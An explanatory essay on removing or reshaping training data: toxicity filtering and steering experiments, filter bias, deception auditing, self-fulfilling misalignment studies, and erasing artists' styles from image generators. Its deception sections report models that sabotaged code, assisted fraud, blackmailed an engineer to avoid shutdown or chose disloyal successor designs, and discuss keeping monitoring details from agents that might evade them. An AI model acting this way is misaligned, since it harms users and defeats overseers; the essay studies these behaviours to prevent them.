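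An earlier experiment supports this advice. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave a model the openings of toxic web texts and had it continue each one 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 87% of the openings. Removing 78% of the training documents lowered this to 41%. Leaving the training data unchanged and having a separate classifier choose the least toxic of up to four drafts lowered it to 31%. Using both methods lowered it to 8%. But the classifier had learned from comments that people had labelled as toxic, so some part of the system still needed the concept.

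### Adding posts from an abusive forum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added abuse to the training data. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure how entangled a concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

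*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so *E* is 0 when a concept has a direction to itself and 1 when it shares one completely. Suppose the directions for abuse and religion have an overlap of 0.8. An engineer who pushes the activations one unit away from abuse also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for religion, and the model may start to write badly about religion. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift along the direction for religion is a quarter as large.

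Li and colleagues first trained tiny networks that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, but the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of them. Carefully cleaned text contains little abuse, so the direction for abuse in a model trained on it might similarly overlap with the directions for more common concepts.

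They then trained models with about a billion weights, all on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for unrestrained and often abusive discussion, until these made up as much as 25% of the training data. The more of these posts a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic text. Probes also detected abuse better inside the model trained on the most 4chan posts. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's attention heads (components that carry information between words) gave very accurate readings. These heads matter because Li and colleagues used a correction called steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 most accurate heads away from the direction for abuse while the model writes.

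The next table compares a model trained only on clean text with one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. The two toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The first comes from prompts about minorities and disabled people, and the second from openings chosen because they tend to elicit abuse. The last column gives each model's error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, prompts about groups | Toxicity, provocative openings | Prediction error |
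|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on abusive posts made the model more toxic before correction but less toxic after it. The most striking scores, 2.6 and 7.1, came with a large rise in prediction error, so that model had become much worse at ordinary writing. The results with weak steering are better evidence. At almost the same prediction error, the model trained on 4chan posts was less than half as toxic as the clean model on prompts about groups, and somewhat less toxic on the provocative openings. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the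 clean model's.

The explanation has weaker support than the result. Less overlap should mean less collateral damage, but strong steering raised prediction error by 0.61 in the model trained on 4chan data and by only 0.28 in the clean model. Li and colleagues measured overlap directly only in the tiny networks. For the larger models they used probes, which show how easily a classifier can detect abuse but not how much the direction representing abuse overlaps with others.

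The benefit extended beyond steering to a common kind of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. After this training, the clean model had a toxicity of 38.9 on the prompts about groups, and the 10% model had 27.5. After fine-tuning on good examples alone, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

The approach is riskier for a developer that publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model without steering will get a more abusive model than one trained on clean text.

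### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful material in the training data but change its form. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5, then had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. The model turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The researchers wanted to keep the facts and add the moral context, but the published opening of this conversation mentions neither the town nor the year.

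The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of text and gave them all the same safety training, after which the models almost never complied with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and tried the harmful requests again. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of them, while the model trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.

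Adding rewritten versions of the moderately harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. The worst pages were rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and adding these lowered the rate to 25.1%. Adding essays on why such behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful patterns does not learn how to respond to them. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% supports this, but the later improvements may have come simply from the refusals and essays teaching the desired behaviour directly. If so, they might have helped a model that had read nothing harmful just as much. To test this, the researchers would have to write refusals that reveal little about the harm and add them to the harmless pages alone.

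Labelling the harmful text had the largest effect. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, so that the model learned to expect it near such material. When the model writes, a program considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest. With this addition, the models complied with about 8% of the harmful requests, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning. The method depends on the model's ability to recognise harm, which it uses to monitor what the model writes.

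O'Brien and colleagues later tested models from this study and found them less robust than one would expect from these figures. Prompts containing a series of examples of bad behaviour could still overcome the safety training. The filtered versions also did not consistently resist deliberate retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

### Whose writing the filters delete

Toxicity filters also delete harmless text, and they affect some groups more than others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods of making a finished model less toxic. One method doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The paper also compared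 tweets in African-American English with equivalents in white Americans' English. Before any detoxification, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. With a different method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that classifiers learn from. People who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. A system that relies on the classifier then avoids friendly remarks about the group along with the attacks. Xu and colleagues mention a Microsoft chatbot, Zo, that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

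These experiments corrected models already trained on unfiltered text. Welbl and colleagues also filtered training data, and they too found that reducing toxicity most impaired a model's handling of text by and about marginalised groups.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, for example, described no filter for harmful text. The researchers then applied seven published filters to samples of web pages and counted which mentions of well-known people were removed. A list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For women and men from formerly colonised countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. The other four filters aimed at harmful text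 removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, but each also affected a group of women most.

The filters were probably meant to catch some of this text, since the Western women whose mentions they removed most often were pornographic actors. Other deletions were mistakes. One list of hateful terms includes "slave" and "married to", so it would delete sentences about the history of slavery and people's marriages.

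The percentages are small, but Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only sentences that Perspective scored at 0.8 or more, whereas the strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' study removed whole documents that scored above 0.3. Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted the people mentioned in a text rather than the people who wrote it, so their results don't cover dialect.

Two more of the seven filters select text that resembles Wikipedia or popular web pages. Developers sometimes expect these filters to remove abuse as well, but the Wikipedia-based one kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. That may help explain why Longpre and colleagues' writing-quality filter did not reduce their model's ability to identify abuse.

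Deleting harmless text about minorities may also make a model worse at detecting abuse. The model needs to have read both attacks on gay people and harmless text about them, such as wedding announcements, to tell the two apart.

### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that the toxicity studies seem to contradict their own success with biology. They hypothesise that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against propensities, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model that never reads the few documents containing a scientific fact has little chance of working it out from the rest. But it can assemble an insult from words it has read in novels, and the user's prompt can supply the hostile tone.

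Filtering halved toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' study, so the hypothesis has to mean that the propensity survives in a weaker form and is easy to bring out again. Welbl and colleagues' results fit this reading. With 78% of the documents removed, a toxic opening still led to a toxic continuation in 41% of cases.

The hypothesis also covers the principles a model follows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text improved these principles, with no obvious need to filter the rest of the training data.

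Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation. Their filtered model could recognise medical questions by their unfamiliar words, but abuse often uses only familiar words. "The flats are full of vermin" may be a complaint about rats or an attack on the tenants. To tell the two apart, a model has to have learned how people use "vermin" against each other, and a toxicity filter removes the texts that show this.

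The two explanations usually lead to the same prediction, because specialised facts tend to be expressed in specialised words. Their predictions differ for precise knowledge expressed in everyday language, such as a script that fraudsters use to obtain a pensioner's bank details. A filter could keep a model from learning the script if O'Brien and colleagues are right. But if Rathi and Radford are right, it would be hard to train that model to refuse requests for such a script without also making it refuse ordinary questions about banking, because it would already know all the words. Coded slurs are the opposite case. A filter could stop a model from learning a rare slur, but the model could still insult people in other words, and it would not recognise the slur when a user posted it.

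The evidence for O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is indirect, because they compared their own study with others that used smaller models, removed different amounts of text and measured different things. Their biology models answered exam questions and had no training in refusing requests, while Maini and colleagues counted how often safety-trained models complied with harmful requests. Any of these differences might explain why filtering seemed to work in one case but not the other.

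A fairer test would use one family of models, remove equal amounts of text about a scientific subject and text showing a propensity, and allow an attacker the same amount of retraining to restore each. If the hypothesis is right, the propensity will return quickly and the facts slowly. The hypothesis would be wrong if the models stayed polite through thousands of steps of retraining on abuse, or if facts that appeared only in the deleted documents returned as quickly as the abusive language.

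Such a test would still leave rarity as a possible explanation, because the facts in these studies were rare in the training data and abuse was common. Researchers could test the effect of rarity by inventing a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, and adding it to a few thousand documents. They would then train one model with those documents and one without, and measure how much retraining each needs to adopt the habit. If leaving the documents out delayed the habit as much as it delays learning a rare fact, then filtering works on whatever is rare, and the distinction between knowledge and propensities would not explain the results.

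## Deception: removing accounts of it or adding accounts of resisting it

As with abusive language, a developer may want a model that recognises deception but never engages in it. Removing the concept of deception altogether would leave the model unable to do much ordinary work. It could not usefully warn a user about a fake email from "the bank", because spotting a scam means seeing that the sender wants the reader to believe something false. It could help an accountant find invoices that don't add up, but not judge whether somebody had arranged them to hide a payment. Nor could it explain the plot of *Othello*, in which Iago tells Othello that his wife is unfaithful even though he knows she is innocent.

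A model trained without accounts of deception would also be a poor check on other AI systems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while working as autonomous agents. A second model used to check such an agent's report needs to consider that the report may be deliberately false.

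### What an auditor has to notice

An answer can deceive without containing a false statement. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory of human communication according to which people usually deceive by mishandling true information. The paper's auditing system uses a language model.

1. Split the information the speaker had into single facts, and weight each from 1 (peripheral) to 3 (decisive for the reader's conclusion).
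2. Compare each fact with the answer, and score the answer from 0 to 1 for omission, distortion, evasion and vagueness.
3. Average the four scores for each fact to get *m*, then combine the facts using their weights *w*:

deception index = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

In one of their examples, a college with low enrolment and no elite partnerships wants a promotional text. The model writes about mentoring instead of enrolment and never mentions the missing partnerships. Suppose the auditor gives the missing partnerships a weight of 3 and scores of 1 for omission, 0 for distortion, 0.33 for evasion and 0.66 for vagueness. These scores average about 0.5. If the only other fact is the college's location, with a weight of 1 and no manipulation, the index is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4, or about 0.37.

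Cai and colleagues tested the system on 600 answers that human experts had labelled as deceptive or honest. They measured the chance that a deceptive answer gets a higher index than an honest one. GPT-4o scored 0.899 when they asked it directly whether each answer was deceptive, and 0.935 with the full procedure. Scores were much lower on 47 conversations of several turns. Asking directly gave 0.399, which is worse than guessing, and the full procedure gave 0.654.

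A model without the concept of deception might still find contradictions, since that only requires comparing two sentences. Omissions are harder to judge, because every answer leaves something out and most omissions mislead nobody. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.910 when the weights were removed, so that leaving out a trivial fact counted as much as leaving out a decisive one.

### Filtering out text about AI, or adding to it

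Some researchers would remove accounts of deception for a different reason. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a model trained on texts predicting that AI will deceive people may become more likely to deceive them (TurnTrout, 2025, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*). Turner calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

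Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic research papers, news articles, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving, while the other's described them behaving well, often after considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

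The filter deleted every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", as well as documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "deceives". It removed 9.30% of the data from the main stage of pretraining and 7.88% from the final stage, and the researchers replaced this data by repeating other documents. They designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it also removed harmless text, such as a report on a university's discussion of military ethics.

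The models then answered 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or only appear to follow them while being loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effects carried over to new situations.

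The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Main questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Main questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Accounts of misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
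| Accounts of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Filtering helped, but adding accounts of good behaviour helped far more, including on the held-out questions. Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Post-training removed much of the benefit of filtering. On the main questions, the filtered model's advantage over the ordinary one shrank from 14 points to 4, although it was still 10 points when the prompt told both models that they were AI assistants. Doing both was hardly better than adding the accounts alone. Before post-training, combining the filter with the accounts lowered the rate from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the rate was 16% with the filter and 13% without it.

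Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did less well because its training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. A personality test supports this. Before post-training, the filtered model chose more manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers than the ordinary model, and its answers were closer to random. It seems to have learned little about how AIs behave, whether well or badly.

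The accounts of misbehaviour made the model slightly worse on the main questions at first, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers tentatively suggest, much as Li and colleagues did for the 4chan posts, that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But familiarity with misbehaviour does not seem to be enough, because models given such accounts only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training still chose the misaligned action 45% and 46% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Each model also came from a single training run, which cost about $35,000, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance.

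The good accounts may have worked partly because they resembled the test. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about the kinds of situation in the questions. The held-out questions describe new situations, but Claude wrote them in the same format and about the same risks as the other questions.

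The effect survived further training on programming and multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four started giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

All four models had the concept of deception. The filter removed text about AI but kept text about human lying, such as accounts of con artists and unfaithful husbands. The filtered model's lower rate of misaligned choices is therefore evidence that a model's expectations about AI affect its answers, but not that a model without the concept of deception would be safer.

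### From choosing an answer to acting

A model that picks the honest answer in a quiz may still behave badly when it has a task to finish, and models of this size were too weak to test as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on larger models that could act as agents. In the simulations, a model might have the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or to sabotage a rival system's work.

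They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave that way. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations, so the model was not simply learning how to respond to the test scenarios. Fiction worked better here than for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable, or because the documents stated the principles that the stories illustrated.

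Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In their view, when the model had to act as an agent, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and used what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. This explanation fits the result of a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

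Researchers also compared showing a model good behaviour with explaining the reasons for it. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI passed up a chance to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers later got a similar improvement from conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces the dilemma, using about a 28th as much text as the largest set of examples. A developer who erased the concept of deception would have to give up this method, because a model cannot explain why misleading a customer would be wrong if it cannot represent misleading someone.

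Training on situations close to the test can make the test less informative without fixing misbehavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from such examples and almost never blackmailed anyone in the simulations, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers did not test whether filtering out science fiction would have worked as well.

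### Deleting deception from a small model

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception itself from DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million weights. "Deception" meant writing a false statement when the prompt asked for one. Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components called features, and repeated three steps ten times.

1. Find the features that respond much more strongly to false statements than to true ones.
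2. Delete up to 50 of them, stopping before the damage to the model's general language ability passes a set limit.
3. Retrain the model on false statements and measure whether the ability comes back.

The deception score dropped sharply after each deletion but recovered within a few rounds of retraining, often to a higher level than before. Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose steadily from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with other abilities.

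The experiment cannot support so broad a conclusion. The retraining taught the model to write false statements, so a model that had never had the ability might have learned it just as fast. Without such a model for comparison, the experiment cannot distinguish recovery from new learning. Kapelko also acknowledges that there were no control runs with randomly chosen features. Most of the rise in perplexity came during the retraining, and ten rounds of training on a thousand false statements might damage a small model's language even without any deletion.

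The study shows that someone who can retrain this model can quickly undo the deletions. Kapelko first tried blocking the same features throughout, but perplexity jumped to as much as 120 after the first round of retraining, apparently because the retraining had changed what the features represented. A developer who deletes a concept by editing activations and then continues to train the model may therefore have to find the concept again after each round of training.

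Deception is also unlikely to be represented in a single place in a model. Writing a false sentence on request requires little more than knowing the true one and changing it, and a model can do this for a novelist without deceiving anyone. A statement is deceptive because of the speaker's aim and the listener's ignorance, and a model needs to represent both for many honest purposes, such as explaining a misunderstanding.

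### Keeping safety research out of the training data

Research meant to prevent deceptive AI also describes it, and some people would filter out that research too. Turner's argument is one reason to do so. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published experiments, and that Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop this. Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical" but that the mechanism was probably real.

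Another reason to filter out safety research is that it explains how developers catch a misbehaving model. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to get around security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. If filtering works better on precise facts than on propensities, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, it should serve Westover's purpose better than Turner's. Tice and colleagues do not think developers need to filter out discussion of AI in general, but they make an exception for detailed accounts of how to monitor a model's reasoning.

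AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to Turner's concern. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI secretly makes its successor loyal to itself, and Claude drew on that scenario for the question about designing a successor. The group argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, noting that Claude does not behave like the Terminator despite all the science fiction in its training data. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents that described it as cheating on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

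Later evidence weakens this reply. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on accounts of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 22 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, even after both had the same post-training. That post-training was fairly simple, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement from their documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

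The group's other argument, that a single text has little effect among so much training data, is better supported. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens describing misbehaviour, far more than even a large collection of essays would contain, and this raised misaligned choices by only 6 points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Concentrating such text at the end of training had a much larger effect, but a developer can easily avoid this. Removing nearly all discussion of AI gained only 4 points after post-training, or 10 with a different prompt, so removing safety research alone would probably gain less.

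*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it cannot finish a task after being switched off. This is a good objection to relying on a model's ignorance, but it misses part of Turner's point. In replies to commenters, Turner accepts that a model will eventually learn that deception exists. He is concerned that repeated statements that AI deceives people may make the model more inclined to do it.

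Turner and AI Futures Project would both have developers change the training data rather than have people stop writing about the danger. Besides filtering, a developer could label stories about harmful AI as bad examples, much as Maini and colleagues marked harmful passages, or add more accounts of AI behaving well. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, blames the thousands of frightening stories that models have already learned from. The experiments so far suggest that better stories would help most if they came with a clear explanation of how an AI should act and why.

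Developers want to use AI to study how models deceive and to check other models for deception, and filtering out safety research would make a model worse at both. The details of security measures are more promising to filter out, because the agent under supervision doesn't need them. A developer could leave those details out of the models that work as agents and keep them in the models that check the agents' work, as with the versions of a model that lack virology. The agent would still need the concept of deception, for example to warn a user about a fraudulent invoice.

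## Artists' styles and protected characters in image generators

An artist's style looks easier to remove from an AI system than deception, because people usually ask for it by name. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, in 2022, users found that they could produce convincing imitations of working illustrators by asking for art "in the style of" a named illustrator. Researchers responded by trying to remove named styles from the model. OpenAI instead left the styles in its image generators and had them refuse requests that named a living artist.

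### How a name calls up a style

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. To decide what to remove, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes, and the program exaggerates it:

noise to remove = *ε*(*x*) + *α*[*ε*(*x*, *c*) − *ε*(*x*)]

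Here *x* is the unfinished picture, *c* is the prompt, *ε* is the predicted noise and *α* sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. When the prompt is an artist's name, the difference in square brackets carries the style. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) magnified these differences and turned them into images in which they could see the styles.

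Their erasure method uses the same difference in reverse. They keep a frozen copy of the original network and fine-tune a second copy towards this target:

*ε*_new(*x*, *c*) ← *ε*_old(*x*) − *η*[*ε*_old(*x*, *c*) − *ε*_old(*x*)]

When a prompt contains the artist's name, the edited network should predict what the original network would have predicted without a prompt, minus what the name added to the original's prediction. The number *η* sets how strongly the training steers the network away from the name's effect.

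Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh". With *α* at 7.5, the original model uses 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0. Training with *η* = 1 lowers the "Van Gogh" prediction to 0.3, so the edited model uses 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −1.0. The name now pushes the picture away from the style as strongly as it used to push towards it. A model that had never learned the name would behave more as if *η* were 0, and the name would make no difference. Kaleem's suppressed birthplaces showed a similar overshoot.

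The training took 1,000 small adjustments and needed the artist's name but no pictures. By comparison, Stability AI spent 150,000 hours of processor time training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images.

The effect depends on which weights the engineer adjusts. Cross-attention weights connect the words of the prompt to the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues adjusted only these, the model stopped imitating Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, and other styles were almost unchanged. Adjusting the other weights also removed traces of Van Gogh from pictures in many other artists' styles. They chose the cross-attention edit for removing artists' styles. According to the project page for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, some artists may want their styles kept while others want theirs removed.

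### How much of the style viewers still saw

Gandikota and colleagues tested the narrower edit on four modern artists and a manga series. They showed 13 people five real works by an artist and then another image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Each person gave about 170 answers.

| Image shown | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Another real work by the artist | 3.85 |
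| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Unedited model's imitation | 3.21 |
| Model told to avoid the artist's name | 2.22 |
| Model steered away from the style as it runs | 2.00 |
| Model with the style erased | 1.12 |

The unedited model's pictures resembled the artists' work about as much as a similar human artist's did. The erased model's pictures scored close to the minimum, far below the similar artist's, so they had lost more than the features that distinguish one illustrator from another with a similar style.

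Viewers also rated pictures in the styles of artists the researchers had not erased, and found the edited model's pictures more convincing than those from the two steering methods. But the erased artist in these trials was chosen at random from a varied group, so the test is weak evidence about artists similar to the erased one, whose styles the edit is most likely to damage. The researchers acknowledge that the edit occasionally interfered with other styles.

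"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" did not test the erasure of fictional characters. Its closest experiment used the paper's broader editing method to remove ten everyday objects, one at a time. A separate program recognised the named object in 78% of pictures before erasure and 13% afterwards, while its recognition rate for the other nine objects fell from 78% to 63%. Churches were still recognisable in 54% of pictures after erasure, because the model sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. A cartoon character could similarly lose one distinctive feature and remain recognisable.

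Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. In an experiment on nudity, raising the erasure strength *η* from 1 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%.

### Asking for a starry night

Later evaluations found that erased styles can return when the prompt doesn't name the artist. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a model after researchers had used a different method to erase "Van Gogh style". Given the prompt "a painting of starry night", the model still produced one in his style. A user who wants to imitate a living illustrator could likewise name one of the illustrator's well-known pictures or describe the brushwork, colours and subjects.

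*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that erasing one artist puts closely related styles at risk, and that image quality fell noticeably. *DuMo* (2025) found that the 2023 method removed too much when erasing Van Gogh's style, while another method did not fully remove Rembrandt's. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) attributes the limits of unlearning in image generators to concepts being entangled. That fits how artists learn from each other, since two illustrators with the same influences share much of what makes either one recognisable.

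*Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a better result, with 100 artists' styles removed and no loss of general image quality. But a few neighbouring styles can get worse without lowering general quality. All the prompts named an artist, so the test did not cover requests like the one for a starry night. Many of these studies test erasure on Van Gogh, whose work is long out of copyright and probably appears in the training data far more often than that of most living illustrators. The results may therefore not carry over to the artists who want protection.

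Anyone with a model's weights and a few of an illustrator's works could probably get around the erasure of that illustrator's style. They could tie the style to a new word, using methods that teach an image generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. Gandikota and colleagues mention such methods, but their claim that a user could not get around their edit even with access to the weights is too optimistic. Erasure still prevents casual imitation in a published model, whereas a user can simply delete a separate filter.

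### Studio Ghibli and the living-artist rule

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the company said it had made the new generator refuse requests to imitate a living artist's style, and its earlier generator, DALL-E 3, had the same rule. Users then made many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded.

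OpenAI said it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. Creative Bloq's *The OpenAI Studio Ghibli controversy will be test for art copyright* points out that ChatGPT should therefore refuse a request for Miyazaki's style but accept one for Ghibli's, although many people would expect the two pictures to look much the same. In practice, The Decoder's requests for Ghibli pictures sometimes succeeded and sometimes produced a copyright warning, which may have been unplanned output from the language model rather than the result of a deliberate rule.

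The word "living" also means that the rule would not cover the style of an artist like Thomas Kinkade, who is in the 2023 study. He died in 2012, but his paintings will remain in copyright for decades. Excluding him makes sense if the purpose is to protect artists from losing commissions to a machine, but less sense if it is to respect what artists and their heirs own.

Users can get around both name-based refusal and name-based erasure by describing a style instead of naming it. With refusal, OpenAI could add Studio Ghibli to its list of blocked names in a day, remove it if the studio agreed to a licence, and tell users why it had refused a request. With erasure, a developer would have to edit the model again for each change, and users would get a picture in some other style with no explanation. Erasing the Ghibli style so that descriptions couldn't produce it either would probably also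 damage other styles of Japanese animation.

### Styles, characters and particular works

Copyright protects particular works, not an artist's general style. The US Copyright Act does not protect ideas, methods or concepts, and courts generally treat style the same way. The lawyer Evan Brown said of the Ghibli pictures that style "is not explicitly protected by copyright", though the pictures fall in a legal grey area (Tech Edition, 2025). One reason is that a picture in a studio's style can also copy something specific from one of its films.

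Copyright can protect characters in their own right. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, a US appeals court held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. A picture of a user's family in Studio Ghibli's style would not copy any character, but a picture of Totoro, the forest spirit from one of the studio's films, probably would. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek.

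The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a dispute about furniture designs that infringement depends on whether the creative elements of the earlier work are recognisable in the later one. The IPKat's *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* objects that the court did not say who has to recognise them, and a designer might see a borrowing that a layperson would miss.

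The law therefore gives a developer more reason to block specific works and characters than to erase a style. Erasing a style may not remove the works, since a model that no longer responds to an artist's name could still reproduce one of the artist's paintings when a user asks for it by title.

### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, blocking the model from displaying the work does not remove the copy. Courts in England and Germany reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain such copies.

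On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, so the court had to decide whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, according to Wilkins (2025) in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not, because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains.

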